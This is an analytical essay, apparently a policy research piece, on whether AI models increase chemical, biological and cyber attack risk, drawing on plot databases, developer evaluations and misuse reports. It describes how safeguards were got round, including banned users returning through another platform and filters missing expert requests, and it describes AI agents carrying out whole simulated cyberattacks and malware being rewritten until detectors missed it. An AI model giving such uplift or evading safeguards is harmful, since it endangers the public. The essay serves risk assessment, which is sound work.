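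Even when a plot is known to have been abandoned, the reason is often unknown. Clark and Guarrieri (2020), in *Modeling Terrorist Attack Cycles as a Stochastic Process*, used Maryland's data to estimate the stage at which attackers are most likely to give up or be caught. They coded a failure to make a viable weapon as abandonment, reasoning that the attacker then had no choice but to stop. This is reasonable for predicting how plots end but unhelpful for finding near-threshold actors, because it groups people who couldn't continue with people who lost interest.

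In 12 of the 32 plots known to have been abandoned, the plotters moved on to a conventional plot. One UK-based couple planned an attack with the toxin ricin in 2016 and then switched to a bomb. The people behind these 12 plots are better candidates for near-threshold actors than most, because they still wanted to attack and could still organise something. Nobody knows how many problems they still had to solve to get a chemical or biological weapon. Binder thinks many people who carried out conventional attacks may have first considered a chemical or biological one, though nobody has shown this.

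If AI had kept those 12 plots going, some of the resulting attacks would have replaced conventional ones. The total number of attacks might therefore have risen less than the number of chemical and biological attacks. Whether total harm rose would depend on which weapon each attacker could have used to kill more people.

### What an arrest leaves unknown

An arrest can end a plot before its outcome is known. Statisticians call such observations "censored" and can often correct for them, provided that the interrupted plots resemble those that continued.

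Suppose 100 plots reach production. The police stop 40 of them, and 30 of the other 60 produce a weapon. If the police had picked the 40 at random, half of them would also have succeeded, and the pass rate at production would be 50%. But careless plotters are easier to catch and are probably worse in the laboratory. If only 4 of the 40 would have succeeded, the pass rate is 34%.

Some evidence suggests that plotters are careless. Righetti cites one study in which 26% of lone attackers revealed their specific plans, and another in which 76% leaked something. People who leak information may well make other mistakes, so plots that failed at secrecy would not necessarily have succeeded otherwise.

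However, the police don't usually step in quickly. Righetti also cites research on lone-actor terrorism in general, which found that the average time from the first preparatory act to the arrest was about 1,900 days for lone actors and 370 days for groups. Four out of five lone actors had more than a year. Righetti cautions that it is unclear how much they did in that time. Even so, many had enough time to fail for other reasons first, and an arrest after several years may have ended a plot that was already failing.

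### One bottleneck or many weaknesses?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that they run into trouble at many points. Money and published instructions are not enough, because so much depends on unwritten skill and on how well an organisation manages the people who have it. People learn this skill through practice and by working beside someone who already has it. A group can lose it when one person leaves, and secrecy makes it harder to pass on. If she is right, plotters who had solved the problem that stopped them would often have failed at the next stage.

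Alternatively, a plot may have failed because of a single stage, and the attackers would have completed the others. The near-threshold claim depends on this being true of at least some attackers.

Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programmes had the same leaders, the same source of money and the same need for secrecy, but the chemical programme killed people and the biological one, as far as anyone knows, did not. A general weakness in the organisation should have made both fail, so the comparison suggests a bottleneck somewhere in the biological work.

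Ouagrham-Gormley's account is also consistent with this, because unwritten skill is specific to a field. The man who led the sarin work had a master's degree in organic chemistry, which would have been little help with biology. On that view, the bottleneck was a lack of practical experience, and the disagreement is over whether to count that lack as one problem or many. The near-threshold claim depends on whether AI could make up for it. Correcting one mistake would be of little use to a team that keeps making new ones, but a chatbot that could replace an experienced colleague might remove the whole difficulty.

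The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed about how serious this obstacle still is. Some stressed that new students need months to carry out such procedures, even under supervision. Others replied that some people learn quickly. Righetti also reports the objection that many examples of unwritten skill date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have become simpler since. If that is right, histories of old programmes overstate how much this obstacle would hinder an attacker today, with or without AI.

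The sarin attack fits the organisational account better than its row in the table suggests, because the threat of a raid made the attackers rush, which led to poor delivery. The Sydney plot also fits this account, because the cell changed its plan twice and failed each time, as one would expect of people with more than one weakness. The Cologne plot fits the bottleneck account if the plotter could have delivered what he had made. The al-Qaeda programme ended too early to support either account.

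Many of Righetti's interviewees rejected the idea of a single hard step that blocks every attempt at causing an epidemic, or whose removal would make success certain. They compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Near-threshold actors, who have overcome every obstacle but one, could still exist, because the remaining obstacle can differ from one attacker to another. One might be a biologist who can't obtain materials, and another a well-supplied group without a biologist.

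### Attackers who avoided the hard stages

Skill seems to have mattered less in past attacks than the debate about AI would suggest. Binder concludes that the people in these databases generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. He counts 12 attackers who each killed five or more people, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. He finds that sophisticated biological work was extremely rare and confined to crimes involving insiders, people whose jobs already gave them access to materials or facilities.

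The evidence about attackers' education is thin. Binder's database of individual attackers covers 541 people but has no information on schooling for 393 of them. Of the 148 whose schooling is known, 54 (36%) had some postgraduate education, so the true share among all 541 could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. The 36% figure is likely to be too high for the whole group, because newspapers probably mention a doctorate more readily than the lack of one.

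Lone-actor toxin plots are mostly missing from the main database because it leaves out purely criminal cases. Four of the five toxin attacks aimed at US presidents since 2012 were purely criminal. Binder's smaller database of criminal events, most of them from 2014 to 2023, contains 71 cases. About 29 involved a biological agent, which was a toxin every time. Only nine of the 29 reached an attack or attempted attack, so around two thirds stopped earlier, though Binder doesn't break them down by stage. The 20 or so that stopped earlier are the closest match, in the six-row table and the databases behind it, to the person of modest means whom people worry chatbots could help. Detailed histories of these cases would be more useful for the near-threshold question than further study of Aum Shinrikyo.

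People who succeed with simple weapons may have chosen them because they knew they couldn't make anything more complex. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, a set of teaching materials, notes that few terrorists have considered using biological agents, fewer have made a serious effort to develop them and fewer still have tried to use them. Records of failed biological plots leave out anyone who ruled out a biological weapon early and bought a gun instead. Lack of ability may therefore have stopped many more people than those records suggest. Most of them were probably far from the threshold, but a few may have given up on a weapon they could nearly have made.

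### AI in the case files

We can learn very little about AI from past plots so far, because few are recent. The last year with more than ten events in the main Maryland database was 2017. All the attacks in it since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia, and its coverage ends in June 2024, when widely available chatbots were less than two years old.

Attackers with conventional weapons have started to use AI. Righetti notes that people with some of the extreme beliefs that might motivate an attempt to cause an epidemic have already experimented with it. He cites the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. According to federal court papers, the bomber had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Asking a question doesn't establish uplift, though. Investigators would have to show that he would have failed without the answer, which prosecutors rarely need to do to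 win a conviction.

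## Does AI add more risk through states and experts who are already capable?

The claim about near-threshold actors covers only the number of attacks, but expected harm is that number times the average harm per attack. AI adds attacks when it gets someone across a threshold, but someone who could already attack may use it both to attack more often and to do more damage each time. Near-threshold actors could therefore carry out most of the added attacks while states and experts cause most of the added harm.

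### Ten small attacks or one large one

Suppose AI enables ten new people to carry out one attack each, and each attack kills 10 people. AI also helps an already capable actor, whose attack would have killed 10 people without AI but now kills 200. The new attackers add 100 deaths and the capable actor adds 190, even though AI has not increased the number of capable actors or the number of attacks they carry out.

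More generally, suppose $m$ new attackers each kill $s$ people. A capable actor attacks with probability $q$, and would kill $b$ people without AI and $k$ times as many with it. The capable actor adds more expected deaths when

$$q\,(k-1)\,b > m\,s$$

The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row, where AI also makes the capable actor more likely to attack.

| Change to the example | Deaths added by new attackers | Expected deaths added by the capable actor |
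|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 190 |
| 25 new attackers instead of 10 | 250 | 190 |
| The capable actor's attack gets 8 times worse, not 20 | 100 | 70 |
| The capable actor has a 40% chance of attacking | 100 | 76 |
| AI raises that chance from 40% to 60% | 100 | 116 |

The order reverses if there are 20 or more new attackers, if the capable actor's attack gets less than 11 times worse, or if that actor's chance of attacking is below about 53%. In the last row, the higher chance alone would add 2 deaths and the greater severity alone would add 76. Together they add 116 rather than 78, because the extra attacks are also more severe.

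Righetti's second scenario works in a similar way, with expected deaths more than tripling although no more people are able to attack.

### The criticism that researchers study the wrong attackers

Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that work on AI and weapons concentrates too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biosecurity at a British think tank.

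Hersman and Nelson also object to the choice of weapon in these tests. Making a chemical weapon or an improvised explosive involves different technical steps from making a virus, so a test of whether a model helps with one reveals little about the others. Some AI companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but no details about chemical or explosive attacks. Hersman and Nelson think this is partly because governments have classified intelligence about attackers, companies have data on how suspicious users behave, and neither sees both.

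These two complaints lead to different priorities. Paying more attention to states means focusing on rare attacks by powerful actors, but Hersman and Nelson also explicitly want more attention paid to less severe, more likely attacks, such as those using explosives and simple chemicals. They are therefore arguing against judging every risk by one attacker with one weapon, not simply for putting severity ahead of frequency.

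The criticism fits much of the public research. Active Site recruited novices, and Righetti left states, larger groups and chemical weapons out of his model. The criticism fits developers' own testing less well, at least since the article appeared. By June 2026 Anthropic had a separate threshold for well-resourced teams and was running trials with chemists who had doctorates. Neglect of a threat isn't evidence that the threat is large, and Hersman and Nelson don't estimate how much harm AI adds through each kind of attacker.

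### Are states deterred?

One reply is that a government that used a biological weapon would risk retaliation against its territory, army and economy, whereas a lone attacker may expect to die anyway. Lone attackers can also be hard to find in time. The FBI says the man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 left digital traces in the months before, but Axios' *Why "lone actors" are so hard to find* (2025) says such traces are difficult to follow. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will reinforce the trend towards lone-actor violence, though it also expects AI to strengthen the governments trying to prevent it.

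History gives this reply some support. The United States and the Soviet Union once had enormous stockpiles of biological weapons, yet very few people are publicly known to have died from such weapons since the Second World War, according to Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a New York Times analysis. The reasons are unclear, but governments may have feared retaliation, found the weapons unreliable or had little use for them.

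AI would add little risk through states only if they were very restrained, because their attacks could be so large. Suppose a state's biological attack would kill 100,000 people without AI and 2 million with it. With these invented figures, a 0.6% chance of such an attack each year would be enough for AI to add as many expected deaths through states as it does through lone actors and very small groups in Righetti's model. At that rate, there would still be a 60% chance of no attack in eighty years, so a long record without attacks doesn't show that the true chance is lower.

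Deterrence could also fail in a war. In Executive Functions' *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons* (2026), the former White House homeland security adviser imagines an adversary preparing a major military campaign. It secretly inoculates its own population, then spreads a disease in the United States to disrupt the deployment of American forces. A government that has already decided on war may fear retaliation less, especially if it thinks the outbreak will look natural. Sherwood-Randall does not estimate how likely this scenario is.

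### Do states need the help?

States can hire experts, so they may already be almost certain of producing a known weapon and gain little from AI advice. Al Mauroni, a defence analyst who replied to Hersman and Nelson, makes a similar argument about motive in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. He argues that states with biological weapons programmes could do well enough with existing agents, and asks why they would want AI to design a new one. An unengineered agent might also be harder to trace to its maker.

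Mauroni also doubts the threat from lone attackers. He grants that an unrestricted model could help with handling and growing an organism, but he thinks getting the right strain and dispersing the product would remain large obstacles. He also expects a disturbed loner to choose a gun. He favors intelligence work against specific states and groups, and better laboratory security.

His argument about existing agents is persuasive for a state that wants only what those agents can do, but weaker for one that wants something new. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and he wants AI companies to deny those countries' researchers access to the most capable models. If he is right, at least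 some governments aren't satisfied with what they have, though developing a weapon is far from using it.

Whether experts gain less from AI also depends on what it tells them. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) compare a world with a few sophisticated bad actors to one with many unsophisticated ones. Publishing something easy to discover does little harm in the first world, because the sophisticated actors probably know it or will soon work it out, but it can be dangerous in the second, where many people could never have found it alone. But they also note that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state gets it and harmless if it reaches a terrorist who lacks the means to use it.

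AI that explains what is already in textbooks should help amateurs more than experts, but AI that solves problems at the edge of current research should help experts more, because almost nobody else can use the answer. As models improve, more of the risk they add could come from helping experts in this way.

### What developers have found with experts

Anthropic has one threshold for each kind of help. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

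Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with safeguards for general release. The company treats the model as having reached CB-1, though it says it can't be certain. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

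Those statements are compatible because CB-2 is about replacing a rare specialist. A model that raised an expert team's chance of success from 10% to 20% would double the expected harm from that team without replacing anyone on it. A finding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold is therefore weak reassurance about the added risk from capable actors. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

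Safeguards may also increase the share of the added risk that comes from states. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unsafeguarded model's biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model, though it doesn't believe states are currently prioritizing this. Suppose safeguards stop nine of the ten new attackers in the earlier example but leave the capable actor a 50% chance of getting full help. The new attackers would then add 10 deaths, and the capable actor would add 95 on average.

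The best-known evidence behind the June judgement comes from an exercise with six biologists who had doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists. Each was paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair spent 16 hours designing a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all the specialist pairs, which suggests that the model made up for missing specialist knowledge. But generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if specialism had no effect on the scores.

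When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists and a slightly newer model, Mythos 5.1, the specialists did marginally better. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card that the graders couldn't reliably tell generalist teams from specialist teams, and that the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Both exercises are consistent with AI narrowing the gap between a trained biologist and a specialist, but neither measures uplift directly, because every team had the model. Graders estimated that the June teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested that estimate.

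Anthropic's June chemistry trial compared seven chemists with doctorates who used the model with three who had only the internet. According to Anthropic, those with the model did significantly better and felt that it had filled gaps in their expertise. Their attack plans were plausible on paper but faced physical and scaling problems that the model couldn't solve. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result a great deal.

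In a separate June trial, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack. Each team included a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic does not describe a group without AI for this trial, so the uplift is the participants' own estimate.

Anthropic thinks expertise increases the gain from AI, at least for scientific tasks. In June it found that the model performed better for users with more expertise, and in September it observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried those errors forward. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 rated their own attack scenarios largely feasible, whereas the plans that Anthropic's science fellows wrote for a similar task were rated only marginally feasible. But experts would also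 have written better plans without AI, so this contrast doesn't show who gained more.

Expert opinions of the model varied too. On a scale where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert, two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The median among biologists was 2, which means it saved them a meaningful amount of time. Anthropic concluded that this model had not reached CB-2 either. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, urges the company to develop new CB-2 tests, enlarge its trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. Larger trials would help most, since a single team or reviewer can now change the apparent result.

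### State-linked researchers who already use AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases of scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. Most had links to state programmes or laboratories. News coverage emphasised requests that Anthropic had blocked, but its safeguards worked unevenly:

| Case | Link to a state | What the safeguards did |
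|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Work planned at a military institute | Blocked the original requests; the platform later regained access |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Not specified | Confined the work to weaker models |
| Immune evasion in poxviruses | State-associated laboratory | Did not block a full grant application |
| Venom-based molecules | State-supported programme | Left the work largely unimpeded |
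| Redesigned toxins | National research programme | Left the work largely unimpeded |

Anthropic banned the accounts it identified in these cases. In the first case, the people running the platform through which the researchers reached Claude returned within days and used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude later gave editorial help with the research. Anthropic's filter didn't block the last two cases because it was designed to keep novices from known weapons, not to stop experts studying new molecules that might also become medicines.

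These cases are good evidence that capable researchers with state links want these models and can often get access to them, but poor evidence of misuse uplift. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases don't show that an attack is imminent. It estimates that the bird flu researcher received limited help, mostly clerical work on data and study design. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. According to Enikos, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy told The New York Times that chatbots' net effect on current biological risk was relatively limited.

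The five cases also cannot show whether states or lone actors gain more. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, and a novice whose first question was blocked by a filter would make a much less interesting case. Experts can also hide a harmful purpose inside legitimate research more easily than amateurs can, so the proportion of harmful projects and the number of people behind them are unknown.

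Intent is clearer in Anthropic's cases involving conventional weapons. A group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software, and test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that they had put a working weapon into service. They already had hardware, technical experience and a reason to build weapons, and they used AI for work that they would otherwise have had to recruit software engineers to do.

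### Near the threshold for a larger attack

Those engineers may have been both capable and near-threshold actors, because a group that can already carry out a simple attack may fail at one stage of a more ambitious one.

In the earlier example, two extra points from AI at planning and at production made Brandt's attack succeed, while Cole needed no help. A hypothetical larger attack kills 200 people instead of 10 and requires a score of 9 at production and 8 at every other stage. Without AI, Cole scores 8 at planning, acquisition and production and 9 at delivery, so he fails only at production. With AI, he passes every stage, but Brandt still fails at three.

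AI has therefore moved Brandt and Cole across different thresholds. Brandt can now kill 10 people instead of none, and Cole can kill 200 instead of 10. In a count of successful attacks, only Brandt's is new, but Cole's accounts for 190 of the 200 added deaths.

Any increase in severity can be written as a series of threshold crossings like Cole's. Let $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ be rising levels of harm, and let $N_j$ be the expected number of attacks that reach at least level $j$. If every attack causes one of these levels of harm, then

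$$\text{expected harm} = h_1 N_1 + (h_2 - h_1) N_2 + (h_3 - h_2) N_3 + \cdots$$

Brandt raises $N_1$ by one and Cole raises $N_2$ by one, so AI adds $10 + 190 = 200$ deaths.

The disagreement is partly about which threshold matters most, which depends on how quickly the number of capable actors falls as attacks get harder. Suppose the larger attack requires ten times the ability, ability follows a power law, and AI lowers both requirements by the same proportion. If the exponent is 1, a tenth as many people cross the higher threshold as the lower one, but each adds 19 times as many deaths, so the higher threshold contributes about twice as much added harm. If the exponent is 2, a hundredth as many cross it, and it contributes about a fifth as much. This assumes that people near both thresholds are equally willing to attack, but deterrence might make states less willing.

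Estimates based on a single kind of attack can understate the harm that AI adds through experts. Biology PhDs accounted for only a small share of the increase in Righetti's model, but he assumed that a release was equally likely to cause an epidemic whoever carried it out. If AI helps PhDs make a more dangerous virus while helping science graduates make a known one, the PhDs' share of the added harm will be larger than their share of the added attempts.

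The two views are not quite the same, because AI can also help capable actors do more of what they already do. Anthropic describes an espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations and was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-linked hacking group. It used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. The group presumably had the skill to do this itself, and AI let it work faster. Any extra intrusions that succeed as a result count against the near-threshold claim.

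## Has AI made low-skill cyber attackers succeed where they would have failed?

AI can increase the number of attacks by helping skilled groups work faster, even if it doesn't enable anyone new to carry one out. AI and security companies also report unskilled people carrying out cyberattacks that seem beyond their abilities. Some of these people probably would have failed without AI, but the reports rarely include evidence of that.

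Companies see only what an attacker did with AI, and have to guess what the same person would have managed without it. Even so, cybercrime should be the easiest kind of misuse to study, because companies can watch some hackers at work and one hacker can attack thousands of targets in a month, whereas serious biological plots are rare.

### Four attackers judged unskilled

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a British seller of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false identities. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, who broke into firewalls (devices that guard a network's edge). In September 2026, Anthropic added the case of a French-speaking "hacktivist" (someone who hacks for political reasons).

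| Attacker | What they achieved | What AI supplied | Why the company thinks they needed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Put capable ransomware on sale for $400 to $1,200 | Writing and debugging the software | Seemed unable to write or fix the complex parts alone |
| North Korean IT workers, 2025 | Got and kept programming jobs | Applications, interview answers, code, messages to colleagues | Seemed unable to do basic programming or write professional English |
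| Firewall attacker, early 2026 | Broke into over 600 devices in more than 55 countries | Plans, tools and commands at every stage | Got stuck when conditions differed from the AI's plan |
| Hacktivist, spring 2026 | Stole about 140,000 records, some showing people's political opinions | Help to exploit a new software flaw; agents that did much of the work | Campaigns like this used to need many skilled people |

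The evidence is strongest for the North Korean IT workers. They had to keep producing work that satisfied an employer, and about 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with holding a job. Anthropic's reconstructed examples of their questions include one about how to use Outlook. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which probably limited how many it could deploy. AI may therefore have helped individual workers hold jobs they would otherwise have failed at, while the government expanded a scheme it could already run.

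The ransomware seller looks most like a near-threshold actor. He could market a product on criminal forums, but Anthropic says he had "only basic coding skills". Anthropic describes no attack that used his software. His customers might otherwise have bought ransomware from someone else, in which case his use of AI led to no additional attacks.

The evidence that the hacktivist needed AI to succeed is weaker. Anthropic presents the campaign as an example of AI closing the gap between low-level activists and advanced hacking groups, but its evidence is mostly the campaign's scale and complexity. The attacker also built a custom scanning tool and a system for managing AI agents. A good programmer who used AI to save time might have left the same evidence.

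The firewall attacker left plans and working notes on a publicly accessible server, so AWS could see the failures as well as the successes. The notes record repeated failures against systems that were up to date or well configured, after which the attacker moved on to easier targets. The attacker got into the firewalls through weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the devices.

AWS thinks a campaign this large would previously have taken a bigger and more skilled team. But the same attacker might have been able to break into 20 firewalls alone, in which case AI made an already successful criminal more productive. In several organisations, the attacker went on to steal complete databases of login details and target backups, which often precedes ransomware. Someone able to break in by guessing a weak password might still have needed help to get that far.

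Trying more targets can also turn failure into success. Suppose an attacker can break into one target in 1,000. If he tries 100 by hand, he has about a 10% chance of getting into at least one. If AI writes tools that let him try 100,000, he can expect to get into 100, even though he is no better at attacking each one. Those successes count as misuse uplift only if he couldn't have made the extra attempts without AI. Automatic scanners are much older than chatbots, and the firewall attacker used free ones.

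Except for the ransomware seller, these attackers used AI for several kinds of work. If they would have failed without it, many of them would probably have failed at more than one stage. Their successes would then be evidence that AI helps unskilled attackers, but also evidence against the claim that most added attacks come from near-threshold actors.

### Experienced criminals and cheap services

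Another case in Anthropic's 2025 report shows how easily a capable attacker can be mistaken for a new one. A criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations within a month, then threatened to publish it unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic doesn't call the attacker unskilled, and he or she gave Claude a file of preferred methods to follow. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person could now do what had taken a team of sophisticated attackers.

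The affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, are a clearer example. Anthropic says that criminals like these were already stealing and selling data before AI, and that AI has increased the scale and severity of their work. In one case, they went from a single stolen access code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Someone who counted only victims would see a sharp rise and might wrongly attribute it to many new hackers.

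Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. This definition doesn't separate attackers who would have failed without AI from those who would have succeeded anyway, so an experienced gang that doubles its output has high uplift. The company also says that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If amateurs can now produce expert-looking attacks, investigators will find it harder to identify the amateurs' attacks.

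Attackers could already buy some of the skill they lacked. Criminals sell stolen logins and ready-made ransomware, and some specialise in one part of an attack. Misuse uplift is what AI adds beyond the other tools available, such as a $400 ransomware kit. For an attacker who would otherwise have bought the kit, AI saves $400, but the attack was already possible without it. AI adds more if the attacker can't afford the kit, doesn't trust the seller, or needs help adapting it to a particular victim.

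AI may also improve a skill that was never the main obstacle. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, studied phishing, where criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and made fluent emails easy to write, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023, then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses.

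Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write obviously suspicious messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Better prose might not help such a scammer. The evidence is limited, because criminals may have been slow to adopt chatbots, and we can infer little from the figures about newer systems that can research each victim.

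### What Anthropic's banned accounts show

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied a much larger group of attackers, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse and classified each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques under 14 broad goals.

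They then gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and the way of accessing it could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to this score. The median was 16 in both halves of the year, and Guru and colleagues say a count in that range might have indicated a well-resourced group five years earlier. An attacker once had to learn each technique or recruit someone who knew it, but a model can supply many of them to anyone. The state-linked group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored the full 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts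 used more than 30.

That group stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out many stages of an attack with little human help. The catalogue has no entry for linking stages together, so a count of techniques leaves it out. Among the listed techniques, the best marker of high risk was moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts used AI for this, and they scored about 10 points above the average.

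Skill was a weak predictor too. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so it accounted for less than 8% of the variation. One possible explanation is that AI let unskilled people do much the same damage as skilled ones, but there are others.

The way Anthropic finds accounts can weaken the correlation between skill and harm in its data, even if AI has changed nothing. Suppose there are 800 offenders, half of them skilled. Among the skilled, 300 do serious harm and 100 do little. Among the unskilled, 100 do serious harm and 300 do little. The correlation between skill and harm is 0.5. If Anthropic notices everyone who is skilled or does serious harm, but only 100 of the 300 unskilled offenders who do little harm, the correlation among the accounts it finds falls to 0.25.

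The skill ratings are also guesses, which Claude made from each user's requests and use of tools. An expert who hands over routine work can look like someone who can't do it, and an expert in one field may ask a beginner's questions about another. About two thirds of the accounts used AI to develop malware, but that doesn't show that their users needed the help. Attackers who never asked for help inside a victim's network may have managed without it, or may never have got in.

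The rise in risk scores doesn't establish that more attackers succeeded. The score includes potential damage and what the model could contribute, so a better model could raise it even if an attacker achieved no more. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They interpret the rise as evidence that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without becoming more skilled, but the accounts in the second half weren't the same ones as in the first.

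### Whom the companies can't see

A company's records cover only people who were caught misusing its services. The firewall attacker used models from at least two companies, so no single company could have seen everything the models contributed. The hacktivist ran the campaign on access codes stolen from legitimate customers. The number of accounts therefore can't be treated as the number of people. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer might not appear in any company's records.

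Public cases may exaggerate the share of AI-assisted attackers who are unskilled, because careless attackers are easier to find. AWS learned so much about the firewall attacker because the attacker left the files unprotected, which a more competent criminal might not have done. Companies also prefer to publish striking cases, and Anthropic acknowledges that the ones it describes aren't typical.

Most importantly, the published cases are mainly successes. If 10 unskilled people succeed with AI, it matters whether 20 or 20,000 tried. It also matters how many of the 10 would have succeeded with other tools, and a list of incidents can't show that.

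### A trial with a comparison group

The RAND trial avoids these problems by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned it to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and some with technical experience, worked on three simulated attacks covering networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

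AI made little clear difference to whether people completed a whole attack. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks with or without AI, and most differences in completion rates were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants.

RAND calls this limited evidence that novices gained more. If half the participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 of them, and the 18-point gain would amount to about seven people. If completion rates were 30% without AI and 48% with it, for example, the margin of error would be about 21 points either way, so the result would be compatible with a very large benefit or none.

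AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. RAND thinks AI gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. This could matter a great deal for someone who would otherwise give up at the start, but it doesn't lead to an additional successful attack if they fail later.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though neither result was statistically significant. The comparison also combines the times of people who would have finished without AI with those of people who finished only because of it. Suppose two novices in ten can finish without AI, each in two hours. AI cuts their time to one hour and enables two more novices to finish in three. The average time among finishers is two hours with or without AI, even though AI has doubled the number of finishers and halved the time for the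 original two.

The models' safeguards may have reduced the benefit, so an attacker using a model without them might have gained more. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

RAND recommends that future studies focus on "key bottleneck tasks", where a little extra help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. To find those tasks, researchers would need to know where each participant failed and whether that person could have completed the other tasks.

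### When the AI does the whole attack

The trial's results soon became dated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs by itself. Using models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve in up to eight hours. Each challenge took it less than an hour, and the total cost was less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in only occasionally, when a process froze.

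An AI agent that reliably carries out the whole attack changes more for near-threshold actors than a better chatbot would. It makes lacking several skills no more of an obstacle than lacking one, so novices, who are probably more numerous, could account for most of the added attacks.

The new test shows what an agent can do, but it did not include novices using one. Sperisen and colleagues infer from it that people with no expertise could now solve the challenges, provided they can install the software. That seems reasonable for these challenges, since the researchers contributed so little. In one case, however, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, so not every solution started from scratch.

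Real targets are also harder to attack than the test challenges. Each challenge contained a weakness that the researchers knew someone could exploit, and had no one defending it. The firewall attacker had AI help at every stage and still failed repeatedly against systems without an obvious weakness. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, who may also be using AI. They expect that unskilled people will very soon be able to exploit many systems with known, unpatched flaws, if they can't already.

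### Counting attackers and successes separately

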